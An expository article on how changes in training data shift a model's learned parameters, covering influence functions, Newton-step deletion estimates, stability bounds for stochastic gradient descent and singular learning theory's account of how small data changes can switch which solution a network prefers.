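# How changes in the data-generating world alter learned model parameters

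## What is being changed, and what can respond?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers to fit the function to a body of data, and different data will usually lead to different parameters. Researchers can partly calculate in advance how much the parameters will change and in which part of the model, and partly find out by training the model again. The answers help with practical problems, such as tracing a model's bias to the examples that caused it. They also bear on the more philosophical question of whether the inside of a trained network depends on the world that produced its data, or only on quirks of how people recorded that world.

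### From the world to the parameters

People write down some of what happens in the world. A company or research group collects this text and splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, and the trained model responds to prompts. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes the later part of this chain, from data through training to the model's internal structure and then its behaviour. It argues that most techniques for making AI systems do what people want act on the data, and so shape the internal structure only indirectly. The earlier steps also matter here, because a change in the world can reach a model only through the written record.

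Text is a skewed record of the world because people seldom state the obvious, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that texts attach to objects with the colours that people name when asked. On all but one measure, the agreement was weaker for objects with a single typical colour, presumably because writers seldom need to say that a banana is yellow. Likewise, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), writers discuss unusual events at length and leave likely ones unmentioned. However, a model trained on skewed text need not be equally skewed. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

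The mathematics starts at the record. Let q be the data-generating distribution, the probability distribution from which training examples come. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text x together with the token y that follows it. The model with parameters w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to that token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability:

L(w) = −E_q [ log p(y | x, w) ]

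A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that example, and the loss rises to about 2.3 when the probability is one tenth. Nobody has access to q, so training reduces L_n(w), the average loss over a finite dataset D of n examples.

One can then treat the learning process as a map, w = A(D, s), where s stands for everything else that affects the outcome, including the random starting values, the order of the examples, and small differences in hardware arithmetic. Each dataset yields a single set of parameters only if s is fixed. Because two runs on identical data will also differ when s varies, any claim that a change in the data altered a model must account for this seed variation.

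### Four kinds of change

*Reweighting* changes how much each training example counts without changing the example itself. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a reward model, which scores responses to guide the training of a chatbot. The data are pairs of responses, each with a label for the preferred one. They raised the weight of some pairs and lowered that of others to reduce the model's tendency to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers.

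*Mixing* brings in a second source. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider a language model whose data come from the Pile, a large text collection, and ask what happens as the data shift slightly toward computer code or legal text. If q′ is the second source and h its share, the new distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

At h = 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from q′. The loss mixes in the same proportions, so its rate of change with h is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. If q′ places all its probability on one example, increasing h gives that example more weight, so the same mathematics covers reweighting. Mixing can also introduce examples that q would never produce.

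*Rewriting* changes what the examples contain. Suppose we suspect that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because many of its training documents mention both names. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test this hypothesis. Researchers find those documents, edit them so that the two names no longer occur together, and train the model on the edited version, starting from a copy saved before it saw the originals. An earlier experiment in *Pythia* (2023) used a similar method with pronouns. The researchers restarted language models of four sizes from a point 7% before the end of training and gave them the same text they had originally seen, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell, and in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, it reversed direction. Such experiments can show that a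 property of the data is a cause of some behaviour, though Nadkarni and colleagues stress that it need not be the only cause. Rewriting also changes only the text and not the world it describes, so the pronoun experiment altered what documents said about men and women without changing anything about actual men and women.

*Changing a quantity in the world itself* is harder to arrange, and the clearest case so far uses a very small world. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, take a grid of 16 by 16 sites and fill each site with probability r. They keep only those grids in which a connected cluster of filled sites runs from bottom to top, and they train a network to predict such grids site by site. Nobody edits or selects examples to suit a different r. One turns the physical dial, and the whole distribution of grids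 moves with it, and the loss moves too. If K(x) is the number of filled sites in grid x, Hitchcock and colleagues' derivation gives

∂q_r(x)/∂r = q_r(x) · (K(x) − E[K]) / (r(1 − r))

A slight increase in r raises the probability of every grid with more filled sites than average, in proportion to the excess, and lowers the probability of grids with fewer. For the learner, a small change in this world therefore amounts to a reweighting of examples. This depends on every admissible grid remaining possible at every r between 0 and 1, and on the network receiving the simulation's states directly. Text is not such a perfect record of the world it describes.

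### What counts as a small change

"Small" may refer to the fraction of examples affected, the distance between the old and new distributions, or the size of the change in the world. A change can easily be small in one of these senses and large in another.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. For a mixture with a share h of new data, this distance is at most h, so a small share of new data means a small distance. The earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates how the two measures differ, using points spread evenly along a vertical line. If the line is shifted sideways by θ, the earth mover's distance is |θ|,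 which is small when the shift is small. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, for any nonzero θ, because the old and new lines have no points in common.

If a weather station's thermometer starts to read a hundredth of a degree too high, every record is wrong, but the earth mover's distance between the old and new readings is only a hundredth of a degree. If instead one record in a thousand becomes a reading of a million degrees, the affected fraction is tiny, but the distance is about a thousand degrees. The size of a change in the world can also differ from the size of its effect on the data. When a country moves its capital, one fact changes, but many later documents will differ. A large change in something too ordinary to write about might leave a text collection almost as it was.

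A change in the data affects learning through how it changes the loss as a function of the parameters. Baker and colleagues assume that the probabilities in q_h vary smoothly with h, which rules out the sliding line. Yet if a model's loss varies smoothly with the position of a point, its average over the line also varies smoothly with θ, regardless of how the total variation distance changes. A calculation that starts from a "small perturbation" has to specify the path along which the data distribution changes.

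### Why the parameters are a poor thing to compare

It would be natural to measure the response by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones. The trouble is that very different parameters can define exactly the same function. Take a network with one input and two hidden units, the intermediate elements that each transform the input before the network adds up their outputs:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

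where σ is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Let the first unit have w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 3, and the second w₂ = 2 and a₂ = 5. Now swap the two units, along with their weights. All four parameters have changed, and f gives the same output for every input, because the order of a sum makes no difference. Averaging the two parameter vectors is worse than useless: the original and the swapped network both return 13 at x = 1, while their average returns 12.

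This is permutation symmetry, and the number of equivalent orderings grows quickly with the size of the layer. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other symmetries. In the example above, doubling w₁ and halving a₁ also leaves the output unchanged, so each solution lies on a continuous curve of equivalent ones. In general, a function does not determine the parameters that compute it. Comparing parameters is easier when two runs start from the same saved model, because their units begin in the same order, but even then a large change in the parameters may barely change the function.

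Researchers therefore use observables, which are numbers computed from the parameters. One example is the loss on a fixed test set, which is the same before and after the swap. A single weight is also an observable, but a bad one for comparing networks. Wang and colleagues use the losses on several sets of test questions, chosen so that a reward model that relies on length and formatting will show a different pattern of losses from one that responds to content. The rate at which an observable changes as the data change, averaged over a range of nearby parameter settings, is called a susceptibility.

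### Transformers and the induction circuit

Many of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in a sequence and updates it at each layer. In the standard design, described in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. An attention layer usually contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then uses those weights to combine information from them. Tokens can also represent things other than words. In a second experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, the positions correspond to particles in a granular material, and attention heads move information between particles.

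The best-understood mechanism in small transformers is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If a news story has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the text later reaches "Ms" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Okafor". It uses two attention heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also contains information about "Ms". At the second "Ms", an induction head in the later layer finds the position containing that information and copies its token, "Okafor", as the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "Okafor" and the second "Ms" initially share no information.

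There is good evidence that trained networks contain such a circuit, though the description is a simplification. In a replication printed with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version. With perfect attention to the previous token, the earlier head kept 99% of its contribution to lowering the loss. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and a rule that also matched pairs of tokens added another 10%. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the circuit appears abruptly during training, at the same time as the model's use of context sharply improves. The circuit is convenient to study because its function is known and one can see whether a change in the data strengthens or delays it.

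Baker and colleagues' network has two layers of eight heads each and about three million parameters. They obtain an observable for one head by considering how the loss varies when that head's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. A head's index has no meaning outside its own network, because Zhao and colleagues' permutation symmetry also applies to heads. Heads in two different networks therefore have to be matched by what they do.

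### Predicting well and reflecting the world

A model predicts well, relative to q, when its loss on q is low. To reflect the world, it must, roughly, have some feature that would have been correspondingly different if the world had been different in the relevant respect. Wang and colleagues' reward model shows how a model can predict well without reflecting the world. They cite a finding that in open preference datasets the longer response wins between 56% and 63% of the time. Length therefore predicts the label, and a model that scores longer responses higher will gain some accuracy, even though length doesn't make an answer more correct. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more generally that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and that they may then behave differently on new inputs.

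Reporting bias produces a less obvious gap. Suppose a model perfectly reproduced how often writers attach each colour to the word "banana". It would predict text about as well as possible, but those frequencies depend on what writers find worth mentioning as well as on the fruit. If the writers' habits changed and bananas stayed the same, the model's probabilities would change. Loss on the original q cannot show whether a model's probabilities follow the habits or the fruit. Testing that requires data in which the two vary separately.

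## How far do parameters move when the data have one best fit?

A linear regression usually has exactly one set of parameters that minimises its loss. The same is true of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, when it includes a small penalty on large weights. Because no other parameter values fit equally well, the movement of the parameters is a sensible measure of how these models respond to a change in the data. Statisticians have had a formula for that movement for decades. Researchers also apply it to neural networks, even though they violate its assumptions.

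### Differentiating the zero-gradient condition

Suppose the loss on the original data, L_q(w), is smooth and has a single minimum at w*, where it curves upward in every direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives at w*, then has only positive eigenvalues and therefore has an inverse. Now mix in a share h of data from q′. The loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L_q(w) + h L_q′(w)

Write w(h) for its minimum. The gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a minimum, so

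(1 − h) ∇L_q(w(h)) + h ∇L_q′(w(h)) = 0

This holds for every small h, which means that the left-hand side stays constant as h varies and its derivative is zero too. The share h appears both in the two weights and inside w(h). Differentiating through both and then setting h = 0 gives

∇L_q′(w*) − ∇L_q(w*) + H · dw/dh = 0

and hence

dw/dh = −H⁻¹ ∇[L_q′ − L_q](w*)

The derivation assumed that w(h) has a derivative. The implicit function theorem guarantees this when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some fixed positive number in every direction (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*).

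The term ∇L_q(w*) is zero and could be dropped. It is there because L_q′ − L_q is the rate at which the loss changes with h, and in that form the result covers more than mixtures. For any smooth path of distributions, one puts the rate of change of the loss along that path in its place. In the grid world of Hitchcock and colleagues, for example, a learner with one best fit would respond to the physical dial r at the rate

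dw/dr = −H⁻¹ Cov(K(x), ∇ℓ(x, w*)) / (r(1 − r))

where K(x) is again the number of filled sites, ℓ(x, w) is the loss on a single grid and Cov is the covariance under q. If the gradients were uncorrelated with the number of filled sites, the parameters would not respond to the dial, to first order, however much the grids themselves changed.

When q′ puts all its probability on one example z, the formula reduces to the influence function. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write it for an example that receives a small extra weight ε:

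dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*)

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters should move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*). Replacing z with an edited version adds weight 1/n to the new example and removes 1/n from the old one. Koh and Liang point out that the edit can be any size, because the approximation relies on the weight 1/n being small. The formula therefore applies to discrete changes such as a different word or a flipped label.

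The response of any observable φ(w) follows from the chain rule:

dφ/dh = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇[L_q′ − L_q](w*)

Koh and Liang take φ to be the loss on a test example. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead uses a score for how well one attention head performs its function, such as induction, and restricts the gradients and the Hessian to that head's own weights. If φ is the loss on the original data, its gradient at w* is zero, so the first-order response is also zero. A small change in the parameters therefore barely raises the loss on the original data, which is why a small amount of new data can move the parameters at all.

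### One per cent of points at 100

Replacing 1% of a standard normal distribution with points at 100 moves the mean from 0 to 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the median from 0 to about 0.013.

Both numbers come out of the formula. The mean is the w that minimises the average of ½(x − w)². This loss has a second derivative of 1, and its gradient at w = 0 for a point at 100 is −100, so dw/dh = 100 and a share of 0.01 moves the mean by 1. The median minimises the average of |x − w|. The gradient for any point above w is −1, whether the point lies at 100 or at a million. The second derivative of the average is twice the normal density at zero, about 0.80. That gives dw/dh = 1/0.80 ≈ 1.25 and a predicted movement of 0.0125. The exact answer, the point with half of the new distribution below it, is 0.0127. (The function |x − w| has a corner where its derivative jumps, but averaging over a smooth distribution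 removes the corner.)

The mean is thus about eighty times as sensitive as the median to this change. But if every reading is 0.01 too high, as with the weather station's thermometer, both move by exactly 0.01. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction in which the data change as well as on the learner.

The theory began with such comparisons. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative. His influence curve plots that derivative against the position of the contaminating point. For a standard normal distribution, the mean's curve is a straight line that rises without limit, and the median's is a step from −1.25 to 1.25. Hampel proposed the largest height of the curve as a measure of robustness, and by this measure the mean is not robust at all. Rubinstein and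 Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the idea further back, to an expansion that Richard von Mises published in the 1940s and to Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972.

Regression analysts wanted to know which rows of a dataset were responsible for a result. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, developed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang credit the formula for the effect of giving one example extra weight to Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Datasets were tiny in that period. In one 1980 analysis, for example, Cook and Weisberg used 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang's contribution was largely computational. They showed how to approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a vector without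 forming H, which is too large to store or invert for a model with millions of parameters.

### Loosely constrained directions move most

With more than one parameter, H⁻¹ can stretch the response far more in one direction than in another. Let H have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 along the two parameter axes, and add a weight of 0.01 to an example whose gradient is (1, 1). The formula gives

Δw = −0.01 × (1/1, 1/0.01) = (−0.01, −1)

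The example's loss gradient has the same magnitude for both parameters, but the second moves a hundred times as far. Near the minimum, a displacement u along an axis with eigenvalue λ raises the original loss by ½λu². A one-unit move therefore raises that loss by 0.5 for the first parameter and by 0.005 for the second. The original data constrain the second parameter only weakly, so a small amount of new evidence can shift it.

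Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether each would be readmitted to hospital. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The learned weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. The influence function showed that, for a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The full set of records firmly determines most of this model's weights, but only those four bear directly on the weight for children.

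An eigenvalue of exactly zero would make the predicted movement infinite, and the rescaling symmetry of the previous section's two-unit network produces a direction with a zero eigenvalue. A very small eigenvalue can also make the formula unreliable. In the example above, the second parameter moves by a whole unit, and the formula is reliable over that distance only if the curvature of the loss stays roughly the same.

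### From a small weight to a deleted example

Influence functions are exact only for infinitesimal changes in an example's weight, but people usually want to know the effect of deleting the example entirely. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the fitted parameter is their mean, 2. The gradient for the last number is 2 − 10 = −8 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in the mean from deleting that number is (1/5)(−8) = −1.6, while the actual change is −2.

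The formula underestimates how far the mean moves because it uses the curvature of the loss with the deleted number still included. Deleting the number reduces the curvature, so the same gradient moves the mean further. Recomputing the Hessian without the deleted example and then applying the same formula corrects for this. This procedure is known as a single Newton step, and it is exact for any quadratic loss. Here the curvature of the summed loss falls from 5 to 4, and the formula gives the exact change of −8/4 = −2.

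In an ordinary least-squares regression with d parameters and n examples, the influence-function estimate falls short of the true movement by a fraction d/n, averaged over the examples. With 1,000 examples, the shortfall is negligible for 10 parameters but reaches half the true movement for 500. This fits earlier experiments, reported by Rubinstein and Hopkins, in which influence functions captured the qualitative effect of a deletion but often underestimated its size, especially in high dimensions.

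Rubinstein and Hopkins work out the errors for logistic regression on normally distributed features. They assume that the number of features d and the number of deleted examples k are both much smaller than √n. For k examples chosen at random, the expected error of the Newton step is of order kd/n², apart from logarithmic factors. The influence function differs from the Newton step by an amount of order

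(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

Deleting one example from the training data of a model with 100 features gives the influence function roughly ten times the error of the Newton step, though both errors are small in this setting. Rubinstein and Hopkins chose this model because both errors can be calculated, and they do not present it as representative of real data. Earlier theorems gave much looser guarantees and required strong convexity everywhere, which even logistic regression may lack, whereas Rubinstein and Hopkins require it only near the Newton step.

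The influence function is still more widely used than the Newton step because it can use the same inverse Hessian for every deletion, while the Newton step needs a new one for each set of examples. Influence functions are also additive, so the predicted effect of deleting a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. The approximation can be accurate on real data. When Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched those they found by deleting single images and retraining. But Bae and colleagues report that the match is often poor in deep networks.

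### Forgetting an example with Bayes' rule

Bayesian statistics gives another way to derive the same formula, without starting at a minimum. Learning multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of each example to produce a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters. Forgetting an example means dividing by its likelihood. Suppose we start with a uniform prior and see a coin land heads seven times and tails three times. The posterior depends only on these counts, so we can forget one head by subtracting 1 from the heads count, without reprocessing the other nine tosses. The expected probability of heads then falls from 8/12 to 7/11.

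Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, extend this subtraction to models that have no such convenient posterior. Many standard families of distributions have coordinates λ, called natural parameters, in which multiplying two distributions amounts to adding their coordinates. The counts in the coin example play this part. Nickl and colleagues then use the Bayesian learning rule, a framework that recasts common training algorithms as repeated updates of an approximate posterior. Each update contains a separate term for each example, and the estimated effect of leaving out a set M of examples comes from subtracting their terms:

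λ(without M) − λ = ρ Σ_{j∈M} g̃_j(λ)

Here ρ is the learning rate, and g̃_j is the natural gradient of example j. One computes it by averaging the example's loss over the current posterior, taking the gradient with respect to λ, and rescaling by a matrix that measures how strongly the distribution changes with λ.

The influence function is a special case. If the posterior is normal with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹, where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss, and each gradient is evaluated at w* instead of averaged over the posterior, the equation gives H⁻¹∇ℓ per unit of weight removed. This is Koh and Liang's formula with the opposite sign, because the example loses weight.

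The Memory-Perturbation Equation can be applied before training has finished. The influence function relies on a zero gradient, which a network that stops training early may never reach. For a model in mid-training, the equation amounts to taking the algorithm's step on the omitted example backwards. That step is the gradient multiplied by H⁻¹ under Newton's method and the gradient alone under plain stochastic gradient descent, so the right measure of sensitivity depends on how one trains the model. The equation also works for losses with corners, because averaging over the posterior smooths them, much as averaging over the data did for the median.

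With a normal posterior, the equation also separates two causes of high sensitivity. Leaving out example i changes the model's output on that example by approximately

v_i × e_i

where e_i is the prediction error and v_i the variance of the prediction under the posterior. For linear regression this is exact if one computes v_i without the example. In the five-number case the error on the last number is −8, the variance is 1/4, and the product is the −2 found above. An example the model already predicts perfectly has no influence at this order, however unusual it is. A badly predicted one matters most where the posterior is wide, and the posterior is wide in the loosely constrained directions.

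These products take little enough computation to be calculated during training. Nickl and colleagues added v_i e_i to the model's output on each training example to estimate how well the model would have predicted that example without training on it. In a 20-layer image classifier whose training algorithm maintained its own estimate of the posterior's width, the resulting estimate followed a similar trend to the test loss throughout training, and it required no retraining or test data. For a smaller network trained by stochastic gradient descent, estimates based on a crude approximation of the Hessian did not track the test loss well.

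### A ceiling on the movement

So far the formulas have estimated a movement. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove an upper limit on it. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which picks an example at random at each step t and moves the parameters against its gradient by a step size α_t. Two runs start from the same parameters and pick the same positions in the same order, but their datasets differ in one of n examples. For losses that meet certain conditions, the expected distance between the final parameters satisfies

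E‖w_T − w′_T‖ ≤ (2L/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

In this bound, L is the maximum length of the gradient of the loss on any one example, rather than the loss function itself. The loss on each example must be convex, meaning it never curves downward. It must also be smooth, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance δ changes the gradient by at most βδ for some fixed β. No step size may exceed 2/β.

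The proof tracks the gap between the two runs at each step. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that their datasets share, and the gap does not widen because the loss is convex and the step size is limited. With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs, and each run moves by at most α_t L, so the gap grows by at most 2α_t L. On average, a step therefore adds at most 2α_t L/n, and summing over all the steps gives the bound. With 100,000 examples, L = 1 and a million steps of size 0.001, the two runs end at most 0.02 apart on average.

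This ceiling rises for as long as training continues, unless the loss also has a curvature of at least γ in every direction. In that case, Hardt and colleagues obtain a fixed ceiling of 2L/(γn) for any number of steps, provided that the parameters stay within a bounded region and the step size is constant and at most 1/β. The influence function gives the same bound, because swapping one example for another changes the gradient by at most 2L/n, and multiplying by H⁻¹ scales that change by at most 1/γ.

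The bound offers little assurance about deep networks because their losses are not convex. A step on a shared example can then push the two runs apart, multiplying the gap by as much as 1 + α_tβ. If α_tβ is only 0.01, ten thousand such steps allow the gap to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues do prove a result without convexity, but it bounds the change in loss instead of the distance between parameters, and it requires step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t for some constant c. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound grows with the number of steps T as

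T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

When βc is large, the bound is close to T/n, which reaches 1 after about one pass through the data. The loss cannot change by more than 1, so the bound then rules nothing out. Real networks may well respond far less than these worst cases allow, but we cannot tell from the theorem whether they do.

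## What happens when many parameter settings fit the data equally well?

The formulas for a single best fit need the inverse of the Hessian, and a neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse. The smallest example is a network with two weights in series, which multiplies its input by b and then by a:

f(x) = abx

Suppose the data follow y = cx plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. Apart from a constant, the loss is

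L(a, b) = ½(ab − c)²

When c = 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a best fit, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01). At (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve.

If c rises to 1.01, the best fits form a new curve, ab = 1.01, and the data do not determine which of its points should replace (1, 1). The points (1.01, 1), (1, 1.01) and (2, 0.505) all fit equally well, so the classical derivative of (a, b) with respect to c is undefined along the curve. The change in the product ab is still well defined, because ab rises by 0.01 whichever of these points the network reaches.

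Moving the parameters the shortest distance to a new best fit repairs the formula at some points but not others. From (1, 1) it gives a sensible answer, with each weight rising by about 0.005. But if c = 0 and both weights are zero, the parameters sit where the two lines of best fits, a = 0 and b = 0, cross, and every second derivative of the loss is zero there. If c then rises to 0.0001, the nearest best fits have weights of size 0.01, so each weight moves a hundred times as far as c did. In general, each weight moves by √c, which has an infinite slope at c = 0.

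*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change with the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Neural networks are singular because of the swaps and rescalings described earlier, and because some flat directions appear only at particular solutions. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. How freely the parameters can vary at a solution therefore depends on the function needed to fit the data.

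### The volume of good parameters

Counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian does not fully describe this freedom, since a loss can be flat to second order and still rise at different speeds in different directions. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead. Take a solution w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. For small ε,

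V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and C is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears.

Lau and colleagues compare two losses with a minimum at the origin, measuring the area of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For w₁² + w₂², this area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, it is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first area by the same factor but the second by only a factor of 10. A low λ therefore means that many good parameters remain even when ε is very small.

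In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, because each direction contributes a factor of √ε to the volume. In the network with two weights in series, the data constrain only one direction when c = 1, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. At the crossing point for c = 0, λ is also 1/2 but m = 2, and the extra logarithm makes the volume slightly larger. A smooth, invertible change of variables can change the Hessian's eigenvalues but not λ.

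Exact values are hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the cases that mathematicians have worked out, which include networks made only of linear layers, and notes that an earlier upper bound for three-layer networks can be far from the known values. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ by sampling. They let the parameters wander randomly near w*, under a posterior that penalises loss and distance from w*, and record how much the loss rises on average:

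λ̂ = nβ · (average L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here β flattens the posterior, which spreads out the samples. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, it averages about d/(2nβ) above its minimum over these samples, and the estimate is d/2, the correct value.

The estimates agreed closely with the theoretical values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. No such check exists for ordinary image or language models, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates between networks that differ in one respect, such as the learning rate, and put less trust in the absolute numbers.

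### A small change in the data can switch the solution

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to

Z_n = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over the region and φ is the prior. The negative logarithm of this integral is the region's free energy, F_n, so regions with low free energy are probable.

A rough argument shows how λ enters. Parameters whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral. What remains is about exp(−n L_n(w*)) multiplied by the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

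F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n

Watanabe proved the precise version, which also includes the term −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), each parameter in a regular model adds ½ log n to the complexity penalty. The penalty is smaller in a singular model, because λ is less than d/2 whenever the best fits form a curve or surface.

The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the better fit wins. With a limited amount of data, a solution with a slightly worse fit can win because it has more room around it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, subtract one free energy from another to get the posterior odds of two solutions. For solutions A and B,

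log odds of B against A ≈ n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose A has λ = 10, B has λ = 20, and n is 1,000,000. Then log n is about 13.8, so B's larger λ lowers the log odds of B over A by about 138. B is favoured only if its loss is lower than A's by more than about 0.000138 per example. If its loss is lower by 0.00013, the log odds are 130 − 138.2 = −8.2, or about 3,500 to 1 against B. If it is lower by 0.00015, they are 150 − 138.2 = 11.8, or about 140,000 to 1 in B's favour. These figures ignore the lower-order terms, which can move the threshold a little. For instance, if m were 2 for one solution and 1 for the other, the odds would change by a factor of about 14.

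The gap between the two advantages is 0.00002 per example, or 20 over the whole dataset. Ten examples could supply it, if A and B previously predicted them equally well and someone edited them so that B gives the correct answer e², or about seven, times the probability that A gives it. That is one example in 100,000. (The calculation assumes that the edits leave the two learning coefficients alone. Wang and Murfet point out that changes in the data can alter those too, and in the formula a difference of one unit in λ changes the odds by a factor of n, here a million.)

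In this example, A and B hardly move, but their posterior probabilities change, and a first-order calculation can miss almost all of that change. Let p be the posterior probability of B. It increases with B's advantage at the rate n·p(1 − p). When the advantage is 0.00013, p is about 0.0003 and the rate is about 290, so linear extrapolation to an advantage of 0.00015 predicts that p will be about 0.006. The true value is above 0.9999. At the threshold, where p = 1/2, the rate is n/4, or 250,000. The posterior average of any observable that differs between A and B therefore barely responds to the advantage on either side of the threshold, but responds very strongly near it.

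### A target that turns gradually

In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll describes a master's thesis that demonstrates such a switch in a small network by varying the true function. The network takes two numbers as input and has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero until a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. The true function is also a sum of two such units. Carroll rotates their weight vectors towards each other through an angle θ. At θ = π/2, about 1.57, the vectors coincide, and a single unit with twice the weight can replace both.

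The model can then represent the truth either by using both units or by putting all the weight on one and leaving the other idle. The first way requires nine parameters and the second only five, since an idle unit needs no particular weights. Carroll sampled the posterior at a series of angles, with four runs of 20,000 samples at each, and found that nearly all the probability lay on the one-unit solution at θ = π/2.

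The posterior already preferred that solution from about θ = 1.26, where the two true weight vectors are still about 36 degrees apart and no single unit can reproduce the function exactly. Its lower complexity outweighed its loss of accuracy. The angle is a dial in the sense of the first section, and changing it smoothly caused an abrupt change in the preferred internal arrangement.

In a second experiment, with three hidden units, two arrangements fitted the original target exactly. One of them had more posterior probability throughout. As Carroll lengthened one of the true weight vectors, the other arrangement fitted worse and worse, until it no longer appeared in the posterior samples. So a change in the target can also remove an alternative without changing which solution is most probable.

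There are two reasons for caution about the first experiment. First, Watanabe's formula requires an analytic loss, one that a power series describes near every point, and units with a sharp threshold violate this. Watanabe has a separate upper bound on the free energy of such networks, which replaces λ with half the parameter count of the smallest adequate network. Second, the prior favoured weights near zero, which may have helped the solution with an idle unit. Carroll found the same preference for that solution with flatter priors, but the sampling became unstable.

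### Does ordinary training follow the posterior?

A posterior weighs every parameter setting, whereas stochastic gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. The idea that the two favour the same solutions is a hypothesis, as Wang and Murfet acknowledge. *Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

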